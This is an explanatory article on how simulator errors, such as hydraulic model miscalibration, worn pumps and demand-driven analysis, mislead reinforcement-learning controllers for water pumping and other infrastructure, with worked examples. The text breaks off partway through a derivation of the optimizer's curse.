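# Simulator errors in reinforcement learning for infrastructure control: how they mislead learned policies, and how to detect and limit the harm

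## Training a controller in a simulator, and what the gap is

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control a system by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Researchers have used it to train controllers for water pumps, traffic signals and the heating and cooling of buildings. Nearly all of that training takes place in simulators, which are computer models of the real equipment, because operators can't let a half-trained program experiment on a live network. Every simulator differs from the real system in some way, so a controller that did well in simulation may do worse on the real equipment. This difference in performance is usually called the sim-to-real gap.

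Water distribution networks are a good place to study the problem because they have few controls, their goals are easy to state, and a bad decision can leave people without water.

### How a utility runs its pumps

A typical utility treats raw water and pumps it up to tanks on high ground, and gravity carries it from there to customers. Pumping typically accounts for 90 to 99 percent of a water system's energy use, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Strategies for Saving Energy at Public Water Systems* (2015). Because the tanks hold a reserve, operators need not pump at the moment people draw water. Where electricity costs more at some hours than at others, they can save money by pumping before the expensive hours. Southern California Edison, an electricity supplier, advises water utilities to fill storage before the peak hours and shut off all or most pumps during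 them.

Many utilities pay a demand charge on top of the charge for their total electricity consumption. It depends on the highest power they draw in the billing period. The UNC Environmental Finance Center describes a utility that fills its reservoirs at night and runs one pump instead of two at its booster stations, which halves peak power at those stations. Ula (2021) reports that operators at California's Cucamonga Valley Water District cut demand charges by 41 percent with guidance from energy-management software.

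Operators do all this through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which lets them read sensors and command equipment. According to the Environmental Finance Center Network, a utility's SCADA can monitor flow, pressure, tank levels, whether valves are open, and the voltage and current of electrical equipment. The control rules on top can be very simple. In the water network of *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a suite of test problems for reinforcement learning, the default rules switch pumps based only on the current tank level. A learned controller could also use the tariff six hours ahead and tomorrow's demand.

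But the program makes mistakes as it learns, because it has to try actions whose consequences it does not yet know. This is called exploration. In the simplest scheme, it picks a random action with some probability ε and otherwise the best action it knows, and ε shrinks as training goes on. On a live network, those random actions would move real water. *Deep reinforcement Learning Challenges and Opportunities for Urban Water Systems*, by Negm, Ma and Aggidis, lists supply interruptions and violations of pressure limits among the possible results of unstable learning. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, warns more generally that the logic in such systems acts directly on the physical world, with significant risk to health and safety. Training on the real network would also be slow. If one episode is one day of operation, a thousand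 episodes would take almost three years.

The controller is therefore trained in a simulator. In water research this is often EPANET, a program that solves hydraulic models, which calculate the flows, pressures and tank levels in a pipe network. The *Gym4ReaL* network runs on EPANET, and the pump and valve controller in *WaterAdmin* (2026) learned from episodes simulated in it. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) describes practical deployment as still difficult in building automation, traffic management, railways and river regulation, where validation is also often confined to a simulator.

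### One facility as a learning problem

In *The Pump Scheduling Problem*, Donâncio, Vercouter and Roclawski (2022) released a simulator of a real facility in Germany and three years of data from when human operators ran it. The data has one-minute intervals, or about 1.6 million time steps.

The facility draws water from wells, treats it and stores it in a reservoir. Four pumps of different sizes, NP1 to NP4, lift it to two identical tanks about 47 m above the pump station. The pumps have fixed speeds, so each is either on or off, and normally no more than one runs at a time. Together the tanks hold 16,000 m³ at a maximum level of 10 m, and the simulator treats them as one. Operators keep at least 3 m of water in them for emergencies. They routinely fill the tanks before the daily peak in consumption and then let the level fall through the day, so that fresh water replaces old.

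To turn this into a reinforcement learning problem, Donâncio and colleagues had to define states and actions. The *state* describes the situation at a given minute. It consists of the tank level, the current water consumption, the time of day, the month, the previous action, how long the pumps have run that day, and whether the level has dropped below 6 m since the day began. The five possible *actions* are to run one of the four pumps or to run none.

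The *transition* is the step from one state to the next. For each minute the simulator looks for the point where two curves cross. One curve gives the head (pressure expressed as a height of water) that the pump can produce at each flow. The other gives the head that the network requires for that flow, which consists of the height up to the tank plus friction losses that grow with the square of the flow. The crossing point gives the pump's flow $Q_t$. If $Q_t$ exceeds the consumption $D_t$, the tank rises, and otherwise it falls. Since 16,000 m³ over 10 m implies a surface of 1,600 m², the update for one minute, with flows in m³ per hour, amounts to

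$$\text{level}_{t+1} = \text{level}_t + \frac{Q_t - D_t}{60 \times 1600}.$$

Consumption comes from the recorded data. The simulator does not generate it, and nothing the controller does can change it.

The *reward* is the score for each minute. Donâncio and colleagues offer two versions, of which the first is

$$r_t = e^{-kW_t/Q_t} - 10\,B_t + \log\frac{1}{P_t+\omega_t}.$$

The first term is larger when the pump moves more water per unit of power, and it is zero when all the pumps are off. $B_t$ is a penalty when the level is below 3 m, and a bonus when the level first sinks into the band between 3 and 6 m, because that means the water is turning over. The last term spreads the work among the pumps. In it, $P_t$ is the time the chosen pump has already run that day, and $\omega_t$ jumps to 30 when the controller switches back to a pump it has used before. The formula leaves out electricity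 price because this facility has no time-varying tariff. Donâncio and colleagues do not assume that either version leads to the best possible operation, and they say balancing several goals in one number is hard.

A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that maps what the controller observes to an action. The operators' routine is a policy too. The *return* is the sum of the rewards a policy collects over an episode, here the 1,440 minutes of a day, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

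$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{1440} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With one-minute steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward six hours away counts for less than 3 percent of an immediate one, so a controller would have little reason to fill the tank overnight for the morning. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the same reward counts for about 70 percent.

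A problem with these ingredients is called a Markov decision process. Donâncio and colleagues use the partially observable variant, in which the controller's observations may not reveal the whole state.

Learning algorithms come in two broad families. Value-based methods estimate $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. (The letter is unlucky, since hydraulic engineers use it for flow.) The estimate has to satisfy the Bellman equation,

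$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state, and the policy then picks the action with the highest value. Policy-based methods skip this step and adjust the policy's parameters directly towards a higher return. When either kind of method trains in a simulator, the rewards and next states it learns from are the simulator's.

### Gap and regret

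Let $J_{sim}(\pi)$ be the return of a policy in its training simulator and $J_{real}(\pi)$ its return on the real system. The sim-to-real gap is

$$G(\pi) = J_{sim}(\pi) - J_{real}(\pi).$$

A positive gap means that the policy does worse in reality than in simulation. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) gives the same definition for any performance measure that is calibrated and applied identically in both settings.

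Some papers use "sim-to-real gap" for a different quantity, which is more clearly called regret. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) defines the gap as the return of the best possible policy on the real system minus the return of the learned policy on that system. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) uses the same formula.

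A policy with a smaller gap can have a larger regret. Suppose a policy earns 100 in the simulator and 80 on the network, where the best possible policy would earn 85. Its gap is 20 and its regret is 5. A more cautious policy that earns 70 in both places has no gap but a regret of 15. A utility can estimate the gap by running the policy on its network and comparing the result with the simulator's, but it cannot compute the regret without knowing the best policy for that network, which is what training is meant to find.

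There is a useful relation between them. Call the policy that scores highest in the simulator $\hat\pi$ and the best policy for the real system $\pi^*$. Substituting $J_{real} = J_{sim} - G$ for both, and using the fact that $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ in the simulator, gives

$$J_{real}(\pi^*) - J_{real}(\hat\pi) \le G(\hat\pi) - G(\pi^*).$$

If a simulator overstates the return of every policy by the same amount, the utility will save less than predicted but will still choose the best policy. It will choose a worse policy only if the simulator overstates its return by more than it overstates the return of the best one.

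### Four kinds of mismatch

Da and colleagues group the causes of the gap by which part of the decision process differs between the simulator and reality: observation, action, transition or reward.

An observation mismatch means the controller receives different information about the same situation in the simulator and in the real system. A simulator usually passes on the exact tank level, whereas a real sensor may drift. If the sensor reads 20 cm too high, a tank at 2.9 m appears to be at 3.1 m, and a policy that has learned to keep the level above the 3 m minimum leaves the pumps off. Negm and colleagues warn that trained controllers can be quite sensitive to faulty sensor data, which could trigger harmful valve movements.

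In an action mismatch, the equipment does not carry out a command as the simulator assumes. In the testbed's simulator, the chosen pump delivers its full calculated flow from the first minute, but a real pump may start late, or fail to start because the command never arrived. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists delay and imperfect execution among the common sources of this mismatch in control generally.

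A transition mismatch is a model error in which the real system moves to a different next state from the one the simulator predicts for the same state and action. For example, suppose the simulator still uses a pump's original curve and predicts a flow of 1,000 m³ per hour, but the pump has worn and delivers only 950. After eight hours of pumping overnight, the real tank holds 400 m³ less than predicted, and its water level is 25 cm lower, just before the morning peak.

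The testbed provides an example of a reward mismatch. In an appendix, Donâncio and colleagues point out that the simulated power consumption is lower than the measured one because the simulator calculates only the hydraulic power, $Q\rho g h/(3.6 \times 10^6)$ in kilowatts, where $\rho$ is the density of water, $g$ the acceleration of gravity and $h$ the head. The real figure is this value divided by the pump's efficiency. With the simulator's formula in the reward above, the flow cancels and $kW_t/Q_t$ depends on the head alone. If two pumps work against 50 m of head, one 80 percent efficient and the other 60 percent, they really use about 0.17 and 0.23 kWh per cubic metre. In the simulator both use 0.14, so a policy trained on the simulated power cannot learn which pump wastes electricity.

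A reward mismatch also makes the gap hard to measure, because comparing returns means little if the simulator and the real system calculate reward differently. For the pumps, the solution is to calculate both returns with realistic power figures. This is not always possible. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), which applies the same four-way split to traffic signals, falls back on regret for the reward mismatch because its simulator cannot compute the real objective.

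The categories overlap in practice. A worn pump delivers less water and may also use more power per cubic metre, so a single fault can change both the transition and the reward.

### The claim that simulator errors mislead

In *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks*, Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied a larger system than the German one, with six pump and valve stations, six tanks and 18 demand zones. One of their controllers also receives 96 electricity tariffs, one for each quarter-hour of the day. They say that simulation errors have limited earlier applications of reinforcement learning to water networks and can "potentially cause the RL agent to learn misleading patterns and actions". Their remedy is to tie the controller to historical operating data.

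Saying that a simulator "misleads" a policy is a stronger claim than saying that a gap exists. It suggests that training draws the policy towards actions that look good only because the simulator is wrong. Simulator errors could instead make the policy a little worse in no particular direction. The inequality above shows what misleading a policy would require, but not whether it happens. To support the claim, we need a reason why the search for a high return would favour the policies whose return the simulator overstates most. We also need evidence from cases in which somebody ran the same policy in its training simulator and outside it.

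## Where hydraulic models and other infrastructure simulators go wrong

Whether a simulator misleads a policy depends on which actions it makes look better than they are, so we need to know where its errors occur and when they grow. Water engineers have compared hydraulic models with field measurements for decades. Many of the errors they have found are small on ordinary days, when most measurements are taken, and grow when the network is under heavy load.

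### What EPANET computes

EPANET, which the US Environmental Protection Agency developed, represents a network as nodes (junctions, tanks and reservoirs) joined by links (pipes, pumps and valves). The user supplies the demand at every junction, the level in every tank and the setting of every pump and valve. EPANET then calculates the flow in each link and the head at each junction. Head includes the junction's elevation, so the pressure a customer gets is the head minus the elevation.

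EPANET's *Analysis Algorithms*, a chapter of the program's manual, gives the two conditions that the solution must meet. Junctions store no water, so the flows into junction $i$ must add up to the demand there:

$$\sum_j q_{ji} = D_i,$$

where $q_{ji}$ is the flow from node $j$ to node $i$, negative if the water runs the other way. The difference in head between the ends of a link must also equal the head that the flow loses on the way, $h_j - h_i = h_L(q_{ji})$.

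In a pipe, most of the loss comes from friction. US engineers usually calculate it with the Hazen–Williams formula, which EPANET's *The Network Model* gives as

$$h_L = \frac{4.727\,L\,q^{1.852}}{C^{1.852}\,d^{4.871}},$$

with the length $L$ and diameter $d$ in feet and the flow $q$ in cubic feet per second. $C$ is the roughness coefficient. Despite the name, a higher $C$ means a smoother pipe: new plastic pipe has a $C$ of 140 to 150 and new cast iron 130 to 140. Engineers have to determine it by measurement, and it can change considerably as a pipe ages. Because of the exponent on $q$, doubling the flow multiplies the loss by 3.6.

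EPANET models the head a pump adds as $\omega^2\left(h_0 - r(q/\omega)^n\right)$, where $q$ is the flow, $h_0$ is the head at zero flow, $\omega$ is the pump's relative speed, and $r$ and $n$ set the shape of the curve. The added head falls as the flow increases.

To find the flows and heads at one moment, EPANET has to solve all these equations together, because the flow in each pipe depends on the heads at both ends. It starts by guessing that water moves at one foot per second in every pipe. It then solves a set of linear equations for the heads, uses them to correct the flows, and repeats until the corrections are a negligible share of the total flow.

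EPANET simulates a day as a series of such moments, linked by the water levels in the tanks. As in the simulator of the German pumping facility, a tank's volume changes by its net inflow over each time step, and its new level is calculated from its volume and shape. EPANET then solves the network again with the new levels, demands and pump settings. A step ends early if a tank fills or empties, or if a control rule switches a pump.

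### Water that customers would not get

By default, EPANET uses demand-driven analysis, which treats demand as fixed, so every junction receives its full demand regardless of pressure. This can produce full delivery at a junction with negative pressure, which the EPANET 2.2 release notes call physically impossible.

Suppose a reservoir stands 30 m above a group of customers who want 10 litres per second, and the pipe to them loses 36 m of head at that flow. Demand-driven analysis calculates that they receive 10 litres per second at a pressure of −6 m.

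Version 2.2 added pressure-driven analysis, in which delivery falls as pressure falls. It uses Wagner's equation. A junction gets its full demand $D$ at or above a required pressure $P_f$ and nothing at or below a minimum $P_0$. In between it gets

$$q = D\left(\frac{p-P_0}{P_f-P_0}\right)^{1/2}.$$

With $P_0 = 0$ and $P_f = 20$ m, the flow and pressure in the example must satisfy both this equation and $p = 30 - 36\,(q/10)^{1.852}$. The solution is about 7.2 litres per second at a pressure of 10.4 m. Customers would get 28 percent less water than demand-driven analysis predicts.

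If the reward counts delivered water, a policy that lets pressure collapse is rewarded for water that customers never received. A penalty on low pressure would discourage this, but the simulated tank would still drain too fast, because the simulator removes 10 litres per second when customers actually draw only 7.2.

Switching to pressure-driven analysis is not enough on its own. EPANET's default required pressure is 0.1 (metres or psi, depending on the units), so a junction gets its full demand at almost no pressure. With a required pressure of 0.1 m, the customers in the example would still receive about 9 litres per second. EPANET 2.2 also applies the same pressure settings to every junction, although a tower block needs more pressure at the street than a bungalow.

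### Sources of error

The other errors come mostly from what engineers enter into the model. *Avoiding Pitfalls in Calibrating a Water Distribution System Model*, by Walski of the modelling-software company Bentley Systems, lists 22 possible reasons why a model and field data disagree. Walski complains that research papers often blame the whole discrepancy on pipe roughness, which is one of the 22. Roughness does vary widely in old unlined cast iron pipes, but utilities are gradually replacing them.

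Demand is hard to model accurately because a hydraulic model needs a value at each junction for each hour, while billing records typically give a customer's total over a much longer period. *Model Update, Field Testing, and Calibration Technical Memorandum* (Ziemann, 2023), a report for the city of Guelph in Ontario, shows how consultants estimate the missing detail. They matched each billing record to the nearest pipe and divided its consumption between the junctions at the two ends. They then calculated an hourly pattern of use for each pressure zone as a whole and applied it to most customers in the zone. For the five largest customers, who used 19 percent of the billed water, they derived separate patterns from two or more weeks of flow measurements. One of the five, the University of Guelph, drew 18 litres per second during the measurements in autumn 2020, when the pandemic kept many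 students away, compared with 27 in the 2019 billing records.

Water use also varies from day to day. Walski (2018), in *Understanding Calibration of Water Distribution Models*, reports that demand at the same time of day can differ by up to about 15 percent for no particular reason. He adds that these differences have little effect on pressure in most North American networks, whose pipes are large, and mainly change how fast tanks fill and drain. They still matter for pump scheduling, which consists largely of managing tank levels. At 1,000 m³ per hour, a 15 percent error moves the level of the German tank by about 9 cm every hour.

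Some of the water never reaches a customer. In 2019, 17 percent of the water Guelph produced (92 of 544 litres per second) did not appear in the bills. The consultants spread this amount evenly across each zone and held it constant through the day. *Hydraulic Calibration of a Water Distribution System Model* (2013) describes a small utility that lost 40 percent of its water to leaks. The utility had no SCADA system, and its modellers lacked data on the shape of the tanks and on which valves were closed.

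Real leaks occur at particular points and lose water faster at higher pressure. EPANET can represent a leak as an *emitter*, an opening whose outflow is proportional to a power of the pressure. With an exponent of 0.5, the value for a nozzle, doubling the pressure increases the outflow by 41 percent. In a model with constant leakage, a policy is not penalized for the extra water that would leak when it raises pressure, or rewarded for the water it would save by lowering pressure at night.

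Pump curves may contain a lot of guesswork even before the pump wears. If the user enters only a pump's design flow and head, EPANET fills in the rest of the curve by setting the head at zero flow to 133 percent of the design head and the maximum flow to twice the design flow. Without an efficiency curve, it also uses the same efficiency at every flow, which distorts any reward based on energy. In Guelph, a booster pump with the manufacturer's curve ran at about 65 litres per second in the model, so the consultants limited it with a simulated flow control valve. Ziemann suggests testing the pump to correct the curve. Walski warns that such valves are very rare in real distribution networks and that modellers often add them in desperation to make flows match. The flows can stop matching as soon as the model is used to predict something new, such as the effect of another pump upstream.

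Crews sometimes close a valve for a repair and forget to reopen it. Sophocleous, Savic and colleagues (2015), in *Advances in water mains network modelling for improved operations*, say years of changes to British networks may have left valves accidentally closed, perhaps for a long time, without the records showing it. Water then takes a longer route than it does in the model. At low flow the detour causes little extra head loss, so nobody notices the closed valve.

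Field measurements have errors too. To compare a pressure reading with the model, an engineer converts it to head by adding the gauge's elevation. If that elevation is uncertain by 5 m, so is the head, however accurate the gauge. At one measuring chamber in Guelph, the modelled pressure stayed more than 30 kPa (about 3 m of water) below the reading. At another chamber less than 200 m away, it stayed within 14 kPa of the reading, so a sensor or an elevation was probably wrong.

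### What the simulator leaves out

Even with perfect inputs, EPANET would omit some of what happens in a real network. Modellers often leave out small pipes and merge junctions to speed up the calculation, which removes the places where pressure might first fall too low. EPANET also calculates a series of steady states, so it cannot reproduce the pressure wave caused by a pump stopping suddenly. Loggers in Guelph recorded brief, sharp pressure drops at three hydrants. At one near a well, pressure averaged 352 kPa over the test period but fell as low as 7 kPa, and one drop coincided with an abrupt stop in the well's flow. Training a policy on steady states does not discourage sudden stops unless the reward penalises switching.

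EPANET also corrects some control errors. By default it closes the links that feed a full tank, so a policy that leaves the pump running never causes an overflow. A real tank may spill unless it has an automatic shutoff. Version 2.2 has an option that lets a tank overflow and reports the spillage rate, but the user has to turn it on for each tank.

Ordinary simulations also omit the communication system, so readings and commands never arrive late. Murillo, Taormina and colleagues (2023) point out in *High-Fidelity Cyber and Physical Simulation of Water Distribution Systems* that engineers therefore cannot use such tools to study faults in the digital links. They built DHALSIM, which connects an EPANET-based simulation to an emulation of the computers and network that carry readings and commands. On a benchmark water network, they showed how anomalies in the communication network changed the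 data the SCADA server received.

How much a delay matters depends on the size of the tank. If a tank loses 1,000 m³ per hour, a reading that is five minutes old overstates the volume by 83 m³. In the German tank, which has a surface of 1,600 m², that is about 5 cm of water level. In a tank with a surface of 100 m², it is 83 cm, enough to run the tank dry or overfill it before the controller reacts.

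### Published tolerances and measured errors

Utilities judge a hydraulic model by how closely it reproduces field measurements. In the UK, modellers often require simulated pressures to be within 1 m of measured ones. According to Sophocleous and colleagues, the UK criteria have not changed since the mid-1980s, although models have become more detailed and sensors more accurate. Ziemann quotes looser figures from the American Water Works Association's Manual M32: 1.5 to 3 m for head and 0.9 to 1.7 m for tank level.

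These tolerances are wide for controlling a tank. An error of 1.7 m in the German tank's level is 2,720 m³, or 17 percent of its capacity. A policy that lowers the simulated level to 4 m before the evening refill might take the real tank to 2.3 m, well into the emergency reserve.

The Guelph report shows how large the errors are in a carefully developed model. The consultants compared the model's output with SCADA data at five-minute intervals on an ordinary day in October 2019 and a high-demand day in July 2020. On the ordinary day, the simulated levels of the three elevated tanks were within 0.5 m of the measured levels for 72 to 81 percent of the time, and the error never exceeded 1.7 m. Pressure errors exceeded 30 kPa for 1 percent of the time in Zone 1 and almost never in Zone 2.

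Demand on the July day was 31 percent higher, which would raise head losses by about 65 percent if every flow rose in proportion. For one comparison, the consultants switched the simulated pumps at set times so that their flow matched the records. This removed any error in pump timing, but pressure errors still exceeded 30 kPa 5 percent of the time in Zone 1 and 20 percent of the time in Zone 2.

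Ziemann concludes that the model matched the data well at most locations and attributes the exceptions to instrument and elevation errors. That may be right for the chamber that disagreed with its neighbour, but it does not explain the east side of Zone 2, where most of the large errors were. The model followed the measurements there for most of the day, then gave too high a pressure for about three hours in the evening, starting when a second pump came on. A wrong elevation would have shifted the pressure by the same amount all day. The report says that the second pump had more effect in the model than in reality, perhaps because people nearby were using more water than the model assigned to them.

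This kind of error matters most for a learned policy because it affects what the simulator shows an action doing. In a simulator like this one, starting the second pump would raise pressure more than it does in Guelph, so a policy that has to keep pressure up could learn to rely too much on that pump.

### Why a night-time check can pass

Suppose a model gives a main a roughness coefficient of $C = 130$, the value for new cast iron, but the pipe has aged to $C = 100$. In the Hazen–Williams formula, the true head loss is then larger than the simulated one by a factor of

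$$\left(\frac{130}{100}\right)^{1.852} \approx 1.63$$

at every flow. At peak flow, where the model gives a loss of 10 m, the true loss is 16.3 m. At night, when the flow is a fifth of the peak, both losses shrink by a factor of about 20:

| | Simulated loss ($C = 130$) | True loss ($C = 100$) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak flow | 10 m | 16.3 m | 6.3 m |
| One fifth of peak flow | 0.5 m | 0.8 m | 0.3 m |

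An engineer who compares measured and simulated pressures at night finds a difference of 0.3 m and passes the model under the ±1 m criterion. But at peak demand, customers at the end of the main get 6.3 m less pressure than the simulator predicts.

Collecting more data at low flow doesn't help. Walski explains in *Model Calibration Data* that an engineer obtains the roughness coefficient $C$ by dividing the flow velocity by a power of the head loss. At night both numbers can be about as small as their measurement errors, which makes the result "essentially 0/0". Thousands of night-time readings can show that a tank level or a pump curve is roughly right, but they are almost useless for estimating roughness or finding closed valves.

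Even on a day of high demand, too little water may flow through the pipes to reveal errors in a hydraulic model's roughness values. *Performance Under Stress* examines part of the Australian utility Unitywater's network, where demand on hot summer days reaches 2.5 times the average. That would multiply head losses by about 5.5, but the observed losses were still small compared with other possible errors, such as wrong elevations and faulty instruments. Engineers usually have to open fire hydrants and increase the flow much further to detect roughness errors.

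A learned pumping policy may also load the pipes in new ways. Operators who pump steadily all day keep flows moderate. If the policy moves most of the pumping into a few hours when electricity is cheap, it sends more water through the same mains at once, and an error in $C$ then has a much larger effect than it had in the engineers' checks.

### Errors that cancel each other

A model can even reproduce every pressure reading, at low and high flow, and still be wrong. In the Hazen–Williams formula, head loss depends on the flow $q$ and the roughness coefficient $C$ only through the ratio $q/C$. Suppose a modeller overestimates every demand and every $C$ by 30 percent. Flows 30 percent larger than the true ones then balance the larger demands at every junction. The ratio $q/C$ in each pipe stays the same, and so do the head losses and pressures, so adding more pressure gauges would not reveal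 the error.

This cancellation is exact only when tanks or reservoirs of known level feed the network and the losses at bends and valves are negligible. A pump would partly reveal the error, because it adds less head at a higher flow. A flow meter at the source would reveal it immediately, and so would the tank's level. If the true demand is 1,000 m³ per hour but the model has 1,300, and the pumps stop for three hours, the real level in the German tank falls by 1.9 m and the simulated level by 2.4 m. A policy trained in that simulator would pump sooner than it needs to. If the modeller had underestimated both quantities instead, the policy would wait too long.

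Walski's *Case Study: Pipe Network Model Calibration Issues* (1986) found that errors can also cancel in a model of a real network with 271 nodes and 307 pipes. The model could look calibrated with $C$ values that differed by a factor of three if other inputs contained large enough errors.

Other pairs of errors cancel at one flow but not at another. Suppose a model has the water level in a tank 1 m too high. At a flow where the true loss in the pipe from the tank is 3 m, the modeller can make the pressure fit by lowering $C$ until the simulated loss is 4 m. If the flow then doubles, the true loss rises to 10.8 m and the simulated loss to 14.4 m. Even with the extra metre in the tank, the simulated pressure is now 2.6 m too low.

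Sometimes an implausible fitted value reveals the problem. Walski says that if a model only fits with a $C$ of 170, smoother than any new pipe, it probably lacks a connection that exists in the field. A $C$ of 15 suggests a closed valve. But 100 and 130 are both ordinary values, so an error of the size in the example above would not look suspicious.

Sophocleous and colleagues tested what happens when modellers overlook valves. They took the layout of a real network with about 8 km of mains and simulated it with two closed valves, one open cross-connection and four leaks. They used the output as noise-free field data, so they knew the correct valve settings and leak locations. They then ran an optimisation program to find the leaks. In one run, they gave it randomly chosen valve settings and roughness values as if these were correct. The program put all four leaks in the wrong places and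 overestimated how much water they lost.

In a second run, the program identified the valve settings before it looked for leaks and roughness. It then found all four leaks and matched the data almost perfectly, with a total error score of 0.1 against 143 in the first run. But it estimated a roughness height of 0.5 mm for four cast-iron pipes whose true value was 2.5 mm. (Roughness height is a different measure from $C$, and a larger number means a rougher pipe.) The program made this error even though the data were clean and included hydrant tests. Noise and unknown demands in real data would make the task harder.

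### Other infrastructure

Other simulators have the same problems. A sewer model uses data from a limited number of rain gauges to estimate how much rain enters the pipes and how fast. That part of the model is not used in dry weather, so a good fit to dry-weather data doesn't show how accurate the model is in storms. Guelph's consultants therefore calibrated the city's sewer model separately for dry and wet weather, and checked the wet-weather version against dates they had not used to fit it.

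In a building simulator, heat loss grows with the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. If a building loses 1.2 kW per degree but the simulator uses 1.0 kW, it underestimates the heating needed by 0.8 kW when it is 4°C colder outside than inside, and by 5 kW when it is 25°C colder. People and equipment also give off heat, so on a single day an error in the simulated heat from these sources can hide an error in the insulation.

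A traffic simulator needs a value for how quickly a queue clears when the light turns green. Suppose the simulated rate is 1,800 vehicles per hour of green, the true rate is 1,500, and the light is green half the time. The approach can then handle 900 vehicles per hour in the simulator but only 750 in reality. If 400 vehicles arrive each hour, the queue clears in both. If 850 arrive, the queue clears in the simulator but grows by 100 vehicles every hour on the street.

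Power-grid simulators resemble EPANET most closely. They balance the flows at each node and calculate the voltage drop along each line from the current and the line's properties. Many treat a customer's power consumption as fixed, just as demand-driven analysis treats water demand, although some appliances draw less power when the voltage falls.

### Learned surrogates

Some researchers replace the physics-based simulator with a faster approximation, called a surrogate. The speed is attractive for reinforcement learning, which may need a very large number of simulated steps. *Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Modeling for Urban Water Networks* (Garzón, Kapelan and colleagues, 2022) reviews 31 articles on surrogates that learn from examples, 17 on water distribution and 14 on drainage. The most common type was a simple neural network, which researchers train on a physics-based simulator's inputs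 and outputs to imitate the simulator.

Such a surrogate inherits the errors of the model it imitates and adds its own. If EPANET has $C = 130$ for a pipe whose true value is 100, the surrogate learns to overestimate peak-demand pressures as EPANET does. Garzón and colleagues report that current surrogates struggle with large networks because they need so many training examples. They also fit only the network they were trained on, so a new main or a closed valve may require retraining. Most return a single number with no measure of uncertainty, so users can't tell which predictions are reliable.

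The risk is greatest for conditions that the training examples did not cover. A simplified physical model still conserves water and predicts more head loss at higher flow in those conditions, so Garzón and colleagues expect it to extrapolate more reliably. A neural network without built-in physics is not guaranteed to do either. If its examples come from ordinary operation, they may not include all the pumps running at night with nearly full tanks, and the network could predict an impossibly cheap refill. Nothing in the surrogate would stop a policy from trying that combination during training.

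## How training turns a model error into a wrong action

If a pump delivers slightly less water than the simulator assumes, a low-cost pumping schedule can lead to a shortage. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose a tank with a surface area of 1,600 m² must supply 8,000 m³ of water every day, and one pump refills it at night. For simplicity, assume customers draw water only in the daytime. The water level starts at 3 m and must not fall below that. The pump delivers 1,000 m³ per hour in the simulator, but the real pump has worn and delivers only 900. The reward is the negative of the electricity cost, with a large penalty if the level falls below 3 m.

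| Hours of pumping | Simulated level after one day | Real level after one day | Simulated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.4 m | 1.9 m | 12.5% less |
| 8 | 3.0 m | 2.5 m | – |
| 9 | 3.6 m | 3.1 m | 12.5% more |

Training selects eight hours of pumping. In the simulator, this raises the level to 8 m by morning, and the day's demand brings it back to exactly 3 m. The real pump delivers only 7,200 m³ in eight hours, so the real tank loses 0.5 m a day. If the utility runs the eight hours as a fixed schedule, the tank is empty after six days. Nine hours would have been enough, but in the simulator they cost 12.5 percent more than eight.

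The learning algorithm is working correctly, since eight hours is the best schedule in the simulator. The schedule works there only because the simulated pump delivers 800 m³ a night that the real pump does not. Training has raised the simulated return by relying on a model error, which is called model exploitation.

An error in the other direction does less harm. If the simulated pump delivered 800 m³ per hour, the learned policy would run the pump for ten hours. The real pump would then deliver 1,000 m³ more than the town needs, which would waste some electricity but leave nobody without water.

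Most learned policies observe the tank level, which corrects part of the error. Suppose the policy reads the level each evening and picks the number of pumping hours that would bring the simulated tank to 8 m. On the second evening it reads 2.5 m and pumps for 8.8 hours. The pump again delivers 10 percent less than planned, and over the following days the evening level settles at about 2.44 m. The tank no longer runs dry, but its evening level stays below the floor.

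A policy that reads the level every minute can keep pumping until the real tank is at 8 m, which takes 8 hours and 53 minutes. That prevents the shortage, though the electricity costs 11 percent more than the simulator predicted. But if cheap electricity lasts only eight hours, the tank is at 7.5 m when the price goes up. That situation may have been rare or absent in training, so we can't be confident that the policy will respond well.

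### Errors that change the ranking of actions

Other mistakes persist no matter how often the policy reads the tank level. For example, the utility might also have a pump B that uses the same power as the worn pump, A, and delivers 950 m³ per hour both in the simulator and in reality. In the simulator, pump A needs 8 hours to refill the tank and pump B needs 8.4, so training chooses pump A. In reality, pump A needs 8.9 hours, and the utility uses 5.6 percent more electricity than it would with pump B. The level readings make the policy run pump A for longer, but they don't show that pump B would have used less electricity.

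If the simulator overstated both pumps by the same proportion, training would correctly choose pump B. So a large error can leave the choice of action unchanged, while a smaller one reverses it. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) calls it "sim-to-real optimality" when the best policy in the simulator is also the best in reality, and points out that an imperfect simulator can achieve this under specific conditions. The inequality between regret and gap from the first section implies the same thing.

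When an error reverses the order of two almost equally good actions, the loss is small. With pumps A and B, it was 5.6 percent of the electricity. The loss can be much larger near a limit such as the 3 m floor, where a few centimetres of water separate an acceptable outcome from a penalised one. Training tends to push policies towards such limits, because keeping spare water in the tank costs money and brings no reward in the simulator. With a weak pump, the learned schedule goes below the floor on the first day, whereas operators who habitually keep the evening level at 4 m would have two days to notice the problem.

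### Why the best-looking policy is usually overrated

A real simulator has many errors, some of which make a given policy look better than it is and others worse. Training keeps the policy with the highest simulated return, and a policy can score highest partly because errors inflate its return. The errors may therefore not average out for the selected policy, even if they do across all possible policies.

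Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed this for decisions in general. Suppose each option $i$ has a true value $\mu_i$ and an estimated value $V_i$, which is correct on average. We choose the option with the highest estimate and call it $c$. Let $b$ be the option that is really best. Since $c$ has the highest estimate, $V_c \ge V_b$, and therefore

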